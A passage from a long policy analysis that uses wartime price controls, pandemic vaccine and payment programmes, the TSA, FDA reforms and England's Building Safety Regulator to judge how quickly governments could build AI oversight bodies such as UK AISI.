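Many sellers obeyed the letter of the rules but raised prices in other ways. Butchers added fat to hamburger, confectioners made smaller chocolate bars from worse ingredients, and landlords stopped maintaining flats. Clothing manufacturers dropped their cheaper lines, and the government repeatedly failed to make them start again. Other sellers charged illegal prices. The Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the controls, reports that the authorities charged about one business in 15 with illicit transactions and warned one in five. FEE, another free-market group, reports that there were between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators at various times.

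The official index therefore understates wartime inflation. The Independent Institute's *A Bogus Example of Controlling Inflation with Price Controls* goes further and argues that the controls failed to curb it at all. Rockoff argues more moderately that part of the stability was an illusion, because the index only partly captured queues, worse goods and black-market prices. Yet Rockoff (1984), in *Drastic Measures*, a history of American price controls, also concludes that controls can sometimes do more good than harm. Controls can have a real effect on prices despite widespread evasion, and imperfect compliance after two years would be a poor reason to call the OPA a failure. But the evasion still counts as part of the result when the OPA is cited as proof that governments can regulate fast.

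### Taxing wages at source

The wartime income tax grew almost as quickly and lasted much longer. About 4 million Americans paid income tax in 1939 and about 43 million in 1945, according to EBSCO. Tax Notes (2022) gives a sevenfold increase over the war, probably because it starts from a later year. The Revenue Act of October 1942 alone nearly doubled the number of people who owed the tax, according to TIME.

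Before the war, people paid income tax each spring on the previous year's income. Tax Notes (2024) explains that officials feared millions of new taxpayers would forget to file or would have already spent the money. Congress therefore turned to withholding, in which employers deduct the tax from wages and send it to the government. The 1942 Act introduced this with a "victory tax" of 5% on income above $12 a week. From July 1943, employers withheld 20% of wages above the exemptions. The three rival bills that the Senate Finance Committee (1943) considered that May all provided for this, and the main dispute was over how much of the previous year's tax to cancel during the changeover.

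The government went from the Revenue Act to general withholding in about nine months. It could do so because it had taxed incomes since 1913 and because employers did most of the daily work. Many employers already deducted money from wages for war bonds. The government had also tried withholding during the Civil War and again between 1913 and 1916, but only briefly and for certain kinds of income.

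Congress limited this programme too. The 1942 Act raised only about half the extra revenue Roosevelt had requested. At the time, taxes were expected to cover about 26% of American war spending, compared with 53% in Britain and 55% in Canada. By the end of the war, the Treasury had shown that it could collect from tens of millions of people, so the low American share in 1942 was probably due more to politics than to administrative limits.

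### Losing the mandate in 1946

By 1946 the US government had ended most rationing, and shoppers were queuing for nylons and finding no butter in the shops. TIME reported that even the harshest critics of the Office of Price Administration (OPA) conceded it had done a creditable job in wartime, while its supporters thought the end of rationing had undermined it. In April more than 50 leading economists, including the free-market thinkers Frank Knight and Henry Simons, urged Congress to keep the controls for another year, until supply had caught up with demand.

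Congress let the OPA's authority lapse that year instead, and sharp price rises and shortages followed, according to EBSCO's *Roosevelt Signs the Emergency Price Control Act*. Some of the rise was wartime inflation that the controls had hidden. The agency lasted until May 1947, but its years of experience were of little use without legal powers or public support. Tax withholding survived, perhaps because it became part of every employer's payroll and brought in money that later governments wanted to spend.

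### Could AI regulators move as fast?

The OPA was most successful with rules that a volunteer could check. Some AI rules could be almost as simple, such as a duty to register large stocks of AI chips or a ban on training runs above a stated size. A government with enough political backing could probably issue and begin to enforce such rules within months. But nobody can check a model's safety against a printed list. The wartime record is therefore encouraging for orders to stop, but much less informative about testing or licensing.

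An AI regulator might need hundreds of people where the OPA needed tens of thousands, because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, while the OPA had to watch shops and landlords in every town. But people who can evaluate frontier models are scarce, whereas accountants and lawyers were fairly plentiful in 1942, and a good one could learn price control from colleagues and a course of lectures. A regulator could borrow staff from AI companies, as the OPA did from industry, but researchers on a year's loan might not change their allegiance the way Galbraith's administrators did during a world war.

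Selective AI rules could also fail the way selective price control did. If a government regulated only the largest training runs, some developers would shift to runs just below the limit, and officials would have to keep widening the rule.

The comparison is weakest on political backing. Americans in 1942 had an enemy, a recent attack, and memories of inflation in the previous war. No comparable consensus exists about AI, and it is unclear whether anything short of a war or a disaster would create one. Even with such a consensus, a well-organised industry might escape controls, as the farm industry did when its exemption kept its prices largely uncontrolled for most of 1942 despite public support for a freeze.

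## What did pandemic programmes build quickly, and what did they inherit?

A vaccine normally takes at least ten years to develop, test and deliver. In December 2020, British and American regulators authorised vaccines against COVID-19 less than a year after scientists had sequenced the virus's genome. The two government programmes that sped this up, the UK Vaccine Taskforce and Operation Warp Speed in the United States, are probably the best modern evidence that a state can do years of work in months. Like the wartime price controllers, the officials in charge had money, political backing and permission to skip ordinary procedures. They also had a lot of inherited capacity, meaning staff, systems, laws and knowledge that predated the programmes.

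### Two vaccine programmes

The British government created the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it worried that civil servants did not know enough to secure vaccines quickly, according to *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) by the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament. The Taskforce's chair reported directly to the Prime Minister. Officials first drew up its formal objectives in May and June, after work had begun, according to *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*.

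Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defence departments, aimed to produce 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The figures below come from the National Audit Office and from GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

| | UK Vaccine Taskforce | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | April 2020 | 15 May 2020 |
| Money committed in 2020 | £2.9 billion in vaccine contracts | About $13 billion |
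| Vaccines backed | Five under contract | Six |
| First authorisation | 2 December 2020 | December 2020 |
| First vaccinations | 8 December 2020 | 14 December 2020 |
| Launch to first vaccination | About eight months | Seven months |

Neither government knew which vaccine would work. In June 2020, British officials estimated a 26% to 77% chance of developing and deploying one on schedule. They had found about 190 candidates worldwide and kept the roughly 50 that could begin clinical trials that year. They cut these to 23 based on how each vaccine would affect the immune system and whether its maker could deliver. They then chose 12 for detailed checks and opened negotiations with six companies. Warp Speed backed vaccines from three "platforms", which are vaccine-making methods that can be adapted to new viruses. Two of these platforms had never produced a licensed vaccine.

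Both governments bought doses before they knew whether the vaccines would work. By 8 December the British government had agreed to pay £914 million up front under its five contracts, to support trials and start manufacturing. If the regulator rejected a vaccine, the government could recover the whole advance under one contract, part of it under two, and nothing under the other two. It also accepted uncapped liability for certain claims over side effects in four of the five. The UK Vaccine Taskforce argued in its own account of 2020 that early deals had secured the first doses and given the health service time to prepare. According to GAO, the American government signed production agreements for all six of its vaccines between July and November, before the FDA had authorised any of them. Pfizer, whose vaccine came first in both countries, took no American money for development, so Warp Speed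 helped it mainly by guaranteeing an order.

### The delays that money removed

Vaccine companies usually work one step at a time. They check safety in fewer than 100 volunteers (phase 1), look for common side effects and early signs of effectiveness in up to a few hundred (phase 2), and then test effectiveness in a much larger group (phase 3). Two companies told GAO they do this partly to limit their losses, because the later phases cost the most and each phase helps them predict whether the next will succeed. Once governments agreed to cover much of any loss, companies could afford to do several steps at once.

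Five of the six Warp Speed companies had begun phase 3 by January 2021, and all five did so before finishing phase 1. One company reviewed its phase 2 data and prepared for phase 3 in three weeks, when the review alone might normally take six months. At least half began human trials before completing certain animal studies. They relied on data from earlier vaccines made in the same way, or ran the animal studies alongside the human trials. Meanwhile, their factories were making doses that would have been worthless if the trials had failed.

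Regulators also overlapped their work. In an ordinary review, the regulator starts reading once a company has submitted a complete application, but in a rolling review its scientists examine each batch of data as it arrives. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) reviewed the Pfizer vaccine this way and approved it for temporary supply on 2 December. Later that month the FDA authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines for emergency use. Each had shown about 95% efficacy in phase 3, with a median of two months of safety follow-up, whereas an application for a full licence typically contains at least six months.

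Governments therefore saved most of the time by removing delays that had protected investors' money. The time needed to collect evidence was much harder to cut. For example, no government could order a phase 3 trial to finish before enough unvaccinated volunteers had caught the disease to allow a comparison.

Both governments also sped up their own procedures. The British business department cut the time for a large investment decision from four weeks to between seven and nine days, and a new panel of four ministers approved all the vaccine contracts in six meetings. In the United States, officials committed about two-thirds of the money through "other transaction agreements", contracts whose terms the parties can negotiate for each project. These avoided much of the delay in ordinary federal procurement.

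Fast approval is dangerous when buyers do not understand what they are buying. During the same pandemic, the British government wasted billions of pounds on protective equipment. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026) reports that the country's public inquiry described a "VIP lane" for would-be suppliers as "misguided" and called for a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement. Comparing the equipment buyers with the Taskforce is a bit unfair, because the Taskforce had far fewer sellers to assess. But it had also recruited people from the pharmaceutical industry who could tell a promising vaccine from a poor one.

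### What stayed slow

In May 2020 the British government announced £93 million to expand a vaccine factory and open it a year early, in summer 2021. By August, officials knew the factory would not be fully operational until the first quarter of 2022. The money had brought completion forward by two or three months.

Warp Speed missed its production goal. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what the two authorised manufacturers were due to supply by the end of March. One factory waited four to 12 weeks for items that had typically shipped within a week before the pandemic. Experienced production managers were hard to find, and Warp Speed officials asked the Defense Department to lend 16 people as quality-control staff at two sites. A programme with a generous budget can hire such people from other employers, but it cannot train new ones within a few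 weeks.

Public trust was slow to build as well. At the end of October 2021, the share of adults in England with two doses ranged from 48% among people of Chinese origin to 86% among White British people, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022). In *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, the public inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, attributes the low uptake in some communities partly to a lack of trust in authority.

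Britain's vaccine programme was a success. The UK Health Security Agency estimated that vaccination may have averted as many as 128,000 deaths by September 2021, and the government had made £8.3 billion available for the programme up to March 2022. That success is a reason to ask how much of the work was finished before 2020.

### Forty years of preparation

The vaccines depended on old research. Pfizer and Moderna used mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, and Hallett points out that researchers had conceived many mRNA vaccines as cancer treatments. Janssen had already used its platform for an Ebola vaccine, and Sanofi had used its own for seasonal flu. All six Warp Speed companies told GAO that earlier work on their platforms had helped with steps they would normally repeat for each new vaccine. One company could rely on more than ten previous animal safety studies.

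Developers also knew which part of the virus to target. Scientists had already studied the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter human cells, in the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and had learned how to hold it in the shape that antibodies recognise best. Without that work, developers would have had to find a target before they could design a vaccine.

Trials could recruit quickly because researchers already had networks of hospitals and clinics. The American government adapted networks it had built for HIV research. Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments rather than vaccines, enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and showed by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. According to Hallett, the drug had saved an estimated 22,000 lives in the UK by March 2021.

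The legal powers also predated the pandemic, so nobody had to draft them, debate them or test them in court during it. Congress had created the FDA's emergency use authorisation in 2004, and British regulations already allowed temporary supply of an unlicensed medicine in an emergency. Warp Speed officials used the 1950 Defense Production Act to put 18 vaccine supply contracts ahead of other orders.

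Even vaccine delivery had a precedent. English health bodies already ran 17 vaccination programmes and had given flu vaccines to 15.4 million people the previous winter. They still had to plan for up to 46,000 staff and new vaccination sites such as stadiums.

The Taskforce was new, and it is the best example here of a public body that grew fast. By December 2020 it had the equivalent of about 202 full-time staff, 80 of whom came from outside the civil service. It had some early problems. Until September, the agencies with the most experience of giving vaccines had no regular senior representatives on its programme board, and by August three health bodies had each set up a separate board to plan the rollout. But after eight months the Taskforce had assembled a portfolio of vaccines, and the British government later used it as the model for the AI taskforce that became UK AISI.

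However, the Taskforce was a buyer, like the officials who ordered weapons in wartime, and it left the MHRA to decide whether a vaccine was safe. Its record suggests a government can assemble a small expert team within months, which is encouraging for AI testing. But it is weak evidence of how quickly that team could learn to license products or enforce rules against an unwilling company.

### What did the regulators already know?

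The FDA had decades of experience reviewing drugs, and industry fees had helped pay its reviewers since the 1990s. The MHRA had inherited a licensing system dating from the 1960s. Both agencies moved very fast in 2020, but they already knew how to regulate medicines.

Their experience mattered most when they decided which steps to shorten. In June 2020 the FDA published guidance on how companies could speed up development, including when they could rely on knowledge from similar products. It later accepted about two months of follow-up for an emergency authorisation. It had reason to think this was long enough, because most adverse events appear within six weeks or so of vaccination. A regulator that had never handled a vaccine could only have guessed that two months was enough.

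The vaccine programmes therefore show what a mature regulator can do under a strong mandate, but they are not examples of a government building a regulator from nothing. Citing Warp Speed as proof that a new AI agency could be licensing frontier models within a year requires explaining what would replace those decades of experience. AI has no agreed equivalent of a phase 3 trial, and no long record of past models from which to judge how many weeks of testing are enough. An emergency law that let an AI regulator skip steps would do little until someone knew which steps were necessary.

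A defender of the mandate view could reply that an AI regulator would not start from nothing either, because it could draw on cybersecurity agencies, export-control offices, courts, and the test methods of companies and independent evaluators. That is a reasonable argument about orders to stop, but licensing needs a tested safety standard, which nobody has yet.

The inherited capacity took decades to build, but it was built because governments and companies paid for it, so it doesn't clearly support the people who want more time. Congress passed the emergency authorisation law 16 years before it was needed for a COVID-19 vaccine. If governments had spent those years waiting, without funding research or trial networks, there would have been little to inherit. Existing capacity also needs continued funding. Hallett worries that it could now "wither" and wants continued investment to preserve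 it.

### Paying people who could not work

Money and urgency were also plentiful in the spring of 2020, when governments tried to support people whose workplaces had closed. Britain and the United States both wanted to replace lost wages, but they had different systems available to do it.

On 20 March 2020 the British government announced the furlough scheme, which would pay 80% of an employee's wages, up to £2,500 a month, while the employer had no work for them. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, opened the scheme to claims on 20 April. It could do this within a month because employers had been reporting each employee's pay to it on or before every payday since 2013, through a system called Real Time Information. Officials could check claims against pay records they already held. By the time it closed in September 2021, the scheme had supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about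 £70 billion.

American unemployment insurance runs through the states, many of which used decades-old software. Some members of Congress wanted to raise each worker's benefit to match their former wage, but officials warned that many state systems could not make that calculation without long delays. In the relief act of 27 March, Congress therefore added the same $600 a week to everyone's benefit, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit. Many low-paid workers received more than they had earned at work, while better-paid workers still lost income. When Congress revived the supplement that December, lawmakers still had no nationwide system they trusted to match benefits to wages, and they again chose a flat amount, $300 a week.

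The American government was much faster where it had the right records. Under the same act, the federal tax agency sent one-off payments to tens of millions of people within about three weeks, mostly to bank accounts it knew from their tax returns. This is a useful check on the comparison with Britain, because these payments and the unemployment benefits shared the same country, law and emergency. The speed of the payments makes it less likely that the trouble with unemployment benefits came from a general American inability to act quickly.

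The comparison shows that inherited systems can determine which policies are available, even to a government with almost unlimited money. It gives weaker support to the claim that regulators need time. The American systems were older than the British one and had deteriorated with age. Pahlka found that California's agency was still trying to replace its own. Many states had let their systems decay between recessions, when few voters cared about them. No legislature could have fixed this within weeks in April 2020, but the states had failed to fix it during the previous decade partly because they lacked the political backing.

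Britain also dealt with employers through one national agency, while the United States dealt with individual workers through more than 50 agencies. Furlough left out many people who did not appear in the payroll data, such as those who had just started a job, and the self-employed had to wait until May for a separate scheme. Paying money is also easier than regulating. The British tax authority paid claims quickly and investigated many of them later, and it lost billions of pounds to error and fraud across its pandemic schemes. A licensing agency that did the same would let dangerous products onto the market before checking them.

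### Test and Trace

England's NHS Test and Trace had a budget of £37 billion over two years but inherited much less. Launched in May 2020, it tested people for the virus, traced those they might have infected, and told them to stay at home.

The Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines government spending, assessed the programme in its *Twenty-Third Report* (2021). In a press release carried by wired-gov, the committee concluded that the programme had "not achieved its main objective" of helping to break chains of transmission and let people return to a more normal life. It noted that England had gone through two more lockdowns and a dramatic rise in cases since the end of October 2020. In the committee's view, the programme had concentrated on delivering its various schemes, but their results were "muddled".

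Test and Trace spent £13.5 billion of its £22.2 billion budget in 2020–21, according to the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021), so a few billion pounds more would probably not have improved its results. The underspend does not prove that the programme was unable to use the money, because planners may have overestimated demand.

Money did buy a very large number of tests. In early 2020 the UK had a reliable test but too little coordinated laboratory capacity, and by March it had temporarily stopped widespread testing in the community, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, a summary of the inquiry's latest findings. Between November 2020 and April 2021, Test and Trace carried out 102 million tests in the community, about two-thirds of them rapid tests, which give a result without a laboratory. By October 2021 the UK total had passed 323 million, according to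 ITV's *Covid* (2021). Measured only by the number of tests, capacity grew within a year of a mandate.

Tests alone do not stop an infection from spreading, because people who test positive also have to stay at home. In its November report on testing and tracing, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) found that people had too little financial and practical support to do so. Local officials also need to know where infections are. In *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7*, a statement for the association of the UK's public health directors, De Souza (2026) says that poor access to real-time data made it very difficult to monitor whether measures were working. The association wants health bodies and local authorities to routinely share data down to postcode level and to agree in advance who does what.

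Some of these failures seem to have come from a lack of time. Agencies that have never shared data need to agree on formats, legal permissions and responsibilities, which is hard to do in an emergency. Lack of time doesn't seem to explain others. Ministers could have decided to pay people more to isolate, and the tax authority had just shown how quickly a British government could send out money. Poor design may explain some of the rest. Test and Trace is therefore good evidence that urgency and a large budget are not enough, but it does little to show that a slower start would have produced a better system.

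The committee's test of success was also harsh. Cases rose in the winter of 2020 partly because a more infectious variant was spreading, and they might have risen further without tracing. Lockdowns and case numbers cannot show how many infections the programme prevented.

The part of this history most relevant to AI oversight is the gap between testing and acting on the results. A well-funded institute could evaluate hundreds of models within a year or two and find serious dangers in some, but that would do little to protect the public if no official had the authority, or the political support, to keep the dangerous ones off the market.

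## What happened when peacetime regulators were given new duties, money and deadlines?

Legislatures more often create or expand regulators after a scandal or disaster than during a war or pandemic. They pass a law, set a deadline and provide some money, though not always enough. Four laws of this kind are a fairer guide to what a new AI regulator could expect. Two gave the FDA new work, and the other two created the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, and England's Building Safety Regulator, which approves work on tall residential buildings.

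### Faster drug reviews from 1992

In 1991 the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies for reviews. It could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs, and they had to add to its existing spending on that work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. In exchange, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months. When Congress renewed the Act that year, the goal became 10 months by 2002.

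Between 1993 and 2001 the FDA spent $825 million from fees, and its reviewing staff grew from about 1,300 to about 2,300, according to GAO's *Food And Drug Administration* (2002). The report also gives median approval times. Priority drugs are those the FDA expects to be much better than existing treatments. Biologics are medicines made from living material.

| Median months to approval | 1993 | 1995 | 2001 |
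|---|---|---|---|
| Standard drugs | 27 | 18 | 14 |
| Priority drugs | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Biologics | 15 | 32 | 22 |

Most of the improvement for drugs came within three years of the Act. But the FDA had been approving drugs since 1938, so the new reviewers joined colleagues who already knew the job. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the money. The Cato Institute's *How have user fees affected FDA* says there is little evidence that changes in the FDA's budget affected its speed before 1992. The fees may instead have given officials a new reason to hurry.

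Biologics came under the same law and had the same source of money, but took longer to approve in 2001 than in 1993. The FDA approved so few that the median approval time varies a lot from year to year. But officials also blamed the science, since gene therapy was new and some companies struggled to make their products consistently. More reviewers seem to have helped least for the kinds of product nobody had much experience with.

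The goals required the FDA to decide on an application by a deadline, but not to approve it. The FDA could therefore meet a deadline by sending the company a letter listing the remaining problems, then start another round of review when the company replied. The share of standard applications that succeeded in the first round fell from 54% in 1998 to 37% in 2001.

Critics suspected that faster reviews were also worse. In 2008 Carpenter, the historian of the FDA's reputation, and two colleagues found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reported that a drug was 3.4 times as likely to be approved in the last two months before its deadline as at any other time in the review, and that drugs approved in those two months had more safety problems later. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA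 prepared a rebuttal. Lurie (2002), in *GAO Report Backs Link Between Drug User Fees and Higher Rate*, cites a survey in which FDA doctors said they had opposed 27 drugs that the agency approved over three years.

The number of drugs withdrawn from sale doesn't show whether the Act caused harm. Of the 259 entirely new drugs that the FDA approved in the eight years after the Act, nine had left the market for safety reasons by the time GAO counted, compared with six of 193 in the eight years before. At the old rate there would have been eight. GAO's four-year figures show a larger rise, from 1.56% of drugs approved between 1993 and 1996 to 5.34% for the next four years, but that is the difference between two drugs and seven, which could easily be chance. The count also ended too early to include Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999 and its maker withdrew in 2004. The bunching is better evidence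 of harm, since it involves comparing drugs that one agency reviewed under one law, although a risky drug might also take longer to review.

The new capacity created problems elsewhere at the FDA. From 1998 to 2000, an average of 10.5% of its medical officers and 14.1% of its statisticians left each year, compared with 4.7% and 3.7% at the National Institutes of Health. Biologics reviewers spent about 12 days a year on training, though the agency recommended 20. The FDA had about 9,000 staff in both 1992 and 2000, but by 2000 roughly 1,000 more worked on drug and biologic reviews and 1,000 fewer on everything else, and it inspected fewer makers of medical devices. The Act's spending rules caused part of this shift, and Congress's failure to fund pay rises caused more of it.

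### Airport screeners

The TSA started with generous funding and almost no staff. President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks. The act gave the agency a year to replace private screeners with federal ones at more than 440 airports.

Hiring was slow for most of that year. Official counts for July 2002 range from about 2,500 screeners to about 10,000. The agency had 26,300 by September, according to Government Executive's *TSA chief* (2002), and it met its deadline in November. By the end of the year it had considered 1.7 million applications and hired and trained more than 55,000 people, as Nextgov's *TSA* (2004) reports. Thousands of temporary contract workers, from trainers to data-entry clerks, did much of the recruiting, according to Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003). The main recruitment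 contract was supposed to cost $104 million but cost about $741 million.

Checked baggage took longer because it required machines as well as people. The TSA was supposed to screen all of it for explosives by the end of 2002. In September its contractor, Boeing, had not yet begun to assess 161 airports, and Congress later gave some airports up to another year.

The TSA took over a screening system that already performed poorly. In tests at 32 of the largest airports in 2002, when most screeners still worked for contractors, they missed fake weapons and explosives almost a quarter of the time (GAO, 2002). The federal workforce doesn't seem to have done much better. GAO criticised its training and supervision in 2003, and a congressional spokesman said the classified parts of the findings suggested that weapons were still getting through (*TSA screeners lack training, supervision*, Government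 Executive, 2003). Some scepticism is reasonable, because the spokesman worked for a congressman who had opposed a federal workforce from the start. But five airports had kept private screeners as a trial, and in 2004 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that private and federal screeners performed about equally badly.

After another decade of experience, TSA screeners still missed banned items in 67 of 70 attempts by undercover investigators, ABC News reported in 2015. The tests differed from those in 2002 and the investigators knew the system's weaknesses, so the result does not prove that screening had become worse. But it suggests that the TSA lacked something other than time or money. People are bad at spotting objects they almost never see, and a screener who misses a real weapon usually never finds out. Better machines and more frequent feedback might have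 helped more than another 10,000 staff.

### Thousands of old drugs

In 1962, Congress let the FDA judge whether drugs work and applied the new standard to existing drugs as well. Companies had two years to produce evidence of effectiveness for drugs that the agency had approved since 1938 on safety alone. About 4,000 of these were still on sale. The FDA had far too few doctors to evaluate them and made little progress for four years.

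In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences, an independent body of leading scientists, to do the evaluations. The academy set up 30 panels of about six experts each. Within roughly three years they judged some 16,000 claims about what the drugs could do and found substantial evidence for only about 30% of them. The agency was small and lacked the expertise to judge the claims itself, but it got that expertise from outside fairly quickly once it asked.

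The experts could only advise, though. The FDA had to turn each finding into a legal order, and companies could first demand a hearing. Upjohn went to court to keep selling Panalba, a two-antibiotic combination that a panel had judged ineffective, and lost in 1970. That year the FDA issued rules defining adequate evidence, so that it could refuse a hearing to a company without such evidence. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973).

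The American Public Health Association had sued the FDA for being too slow, and in 1972 a federal court ordered the agency to finish its drug review within about four years. It missed that deadline as well. By 1984, 22 years after Congress required drugs to be effective, the agency had ruled on most of about 3,400 products and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

A staff shortage explains the first four years of delay, but most of the rest came from the procedure for removing a drug. The FDA could in theory have written its 1970 rules in 1963 and saved several years. But it probably learned what the rules had to cover from the companies' early objections, which it could not have heard before it tried to remove a drug.

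### England's Building Safety Regulator

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in 2017. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a new regulator within the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace-safety agency. Since October 2023, builders have needed its approval, at a stage called gateway 2, before starting most work on residential buildings that are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight to decide on work to an existing one.

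The Building Safety Regulator far exceeded both time limits. Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026) reports that many applicants told a House of Lords committee they had waited up to a year. Propertymark's *Building Safety Regulator told to tackle delays* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Judith Hackitt, whose official review had led to the Act, said gateway 2 was holding up about 30,000 homes. Some of the delayed applications were for replacing dangerous cladding, so people stayed in unsafe buildings while the regulator processed them.

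Two of the regulator's officials explained the delays in the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). They had built the organisation from nothing, and it had nearly 400 staff, including support staff elsewhere in the Health and Safety Executive. But the plan relied on hundreds of assumptions that nobody had been able to test, and many were wrong. There were more applications than expected, and they were of worse quality and took longer to assess. Two private firms stopped checking buildings in 2024, which left the regulator with 50 partly or nearly finished projects and no records of the earlier checks.

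The most damaging assumption was that outsiders would do most of the work. In written evidence, the Building Safety Regulator said it had expected people from local authorities, fire services and private firms to do more than three-quarters of the work on each application, but its own staff did most of it. Assembling each team of outsiders also took five or six weeks, which used up about half the time allowed for assessing a new building before anyone had read the plans.

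Applicants were slow to learn too. The regulator rejected 40% of applications within days because basic documents were missing, and one applicant wrote only that the building complied with the regulations. The guidance was partly to blame, because officials could not explain the application process until they had the detailed regulations, which arrived about a year late. The Health and Safety Executive began commenting on fire safety at the planning stage in 2021, and its objections fell from 57% of applications in 2022 to 17% in 2024. New standards requiring a second staircase explain part of that fall, but the fall also suggests that an industry can need two or three years to get used to a new regulator.

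### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Officials noticed in early 2024 that their forecasts were wrong, and decided that summer to hire many more people. Recruitment took six months, and the new staff's work showed up in the figures three months later. The regulator had been making about 50 decisions a month, and in August 2025 it made 209.

That month the regulator set up an Innovation Unit with its own inspectors and engineers, so it no longer had to assemble a team of outsiders for every new building. The government appointed new leaders, paid for more than 100 extra staff and moved the regulator into a separate body. The House of Commons considered the regulations for the move in 12 minutes, according to Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025).

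In the unit's first year, its median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows that the median for new buildings was 20 weeks by 1 November 2026. That was still eight weeks over the limit, three years after the regulator began this work. Cladding and similar repairs took 32 weeks, four times the limit, partly because officials were clearing old cases. The queue has also grown. The regulator had 1,505 applications in progress in late June 2026, and 1,706 by 5 October according to BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026), after developers rushed to apply before a new levy.

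Nobody yet knows how good the decisions are. The Innovation Unit approved 39% of applications at first and 91% a year later. Applicants may have improved, officials may have become better at helping them, or the unit may have become more lenient. The final inspections should show which of these happened, but no new building that passed gateway 2 has reached one.

A shortage of inspectors will take longer to fix. The officials said only about 600 people were qualified to inspect the most complex tall buildings. If the regulator offers higher pay, it will mostly take inspectors from local authorities, which also need them. Figures from the Building Safety Regulator (2026) show that in June 2026 outsiders still made up 493 of the 645 people who had worked on applications. The government has provided £70 million to address the shortage, but a new inspector needs years of training and experience.

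### Headcount and judgement

| | Law and deadline | Staff | First competent performance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, new drugs | 1992; most reviews within 12 months by 1997 | About 1,000 more reviewers | Already competent; much faster by 1995 | Effect on safety disputed |
| TSA | 2001; one year to replace screeners | More than 55,000 | Checkpoints staffed within a year; competence doubtful | Poor results in covert tests |
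| FDA, old drugs | 1962; two years for companies to supply evidence | Few, plus about 180 outside experts | Panels finished after about seven years; most rulings by 1984 | More than 1,000 ineffective products found, many after years on sale |
| Building Safety Regulator | 2022; eight or 12 weeks per application | Nearly 400 by 2025 | Still over its time limits in November 2026 | Not yet known for new buildings |

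The speed of hiring depended mainly on how much the recruits had to know. The law required only 40 hours of classroom teaching and 60 hours of supervised work for an airport screener, so the TSA could hire from almost the whole adult population. England's building regulator had to compete for a few hundred people. An AI testing body also has to compete for a small pool of people, so a budget as generous as the TSA's would not get it a workforce as quickly.

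Regulators also had procedures early, but the first versions were often poor. The building regulator had a complete process on its opening day, and that process caused much of the delay. Officials had consulted the industry and tested the system with volunteers before opening, so more preparation might not have revealed the problem. They discovered it within a few months of handling real applications, but took more than a year to change the process. A regulator with spare money and the authority to reorganise itself could have changed it sooner.

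The regulators developed judgement last, and difficult cases moved slowly even at a mature agency. After 1992, the FDA processed ordinary drugs much faster, but not biologics. The building regulator's complex new-build cases took a median of 32 weeks in mid-2026, compared with 22 for the rest. If a new AI regulator had to license frontier models, nearly all its early cases would be difficult, and staff would have few routine applications to practise on.

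Time was therefore only one of several things these agencies lacked. The review of old drugs lacked staff at first and a workable legal procedure later. The TSA needed better technology and training. The building regulator was badly designed, underfunded and short of inspectors, and only the shortage of inspectors clearly takes years to fix. But officials would have learned very little without the mandate, because they learned from the cases the law required them to handle. If Parliament had waited until 2026 to create the building regulator, it would probably have made many of the same mistakes four years later.

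### The trouble with famous cases

All four cases are well known, which makes them a biased sample. The TSA's recruitment drive is famous because it was the largest in federal civil service history. The Lords investigated the building regulator because thousands of homes were delayed. If an agency takes on a modest new duty, hires 60 people and does the job adequately by its third year, few people outside the industry hear of it. Someone could pick plenty of famous cases to argue either that states can build capacity quickly or that they can't.

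The sample also over-represents strong mandates. Three of the four laws followed a nationally known disaster, and most regulators start with less support. A legislature that never acts leaves no agency to study, so cases like these cannot show how often a missing mandate was the obstacle.

Comparisons within one case, such as drugs with biologics or federal screeners with private ones, are safer because the law and the period are the same. A better test of the general claim would record when each regulator that a country created over about 30 years first met its legal duties. GAO did something similar for rules when it studied every significant OSHA workplace safety standard from three decades. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for licensing agencies.

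## How quickly did Britain and the European Union build AI oversight bodies?

The peacetime regulators received legal duties and at least some money at the same time. Britain and the European Union each began overseeing frontier AI with only some of these things. Britain gave a new body money and political backing but no legal powers, while the EU wrote a long, detailed law and then hired people to enforce it. Comparing them is useful because one often still lacks what the other built quickly.

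### From taskforce to institute

The British government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, gave it an initial £100 million and modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

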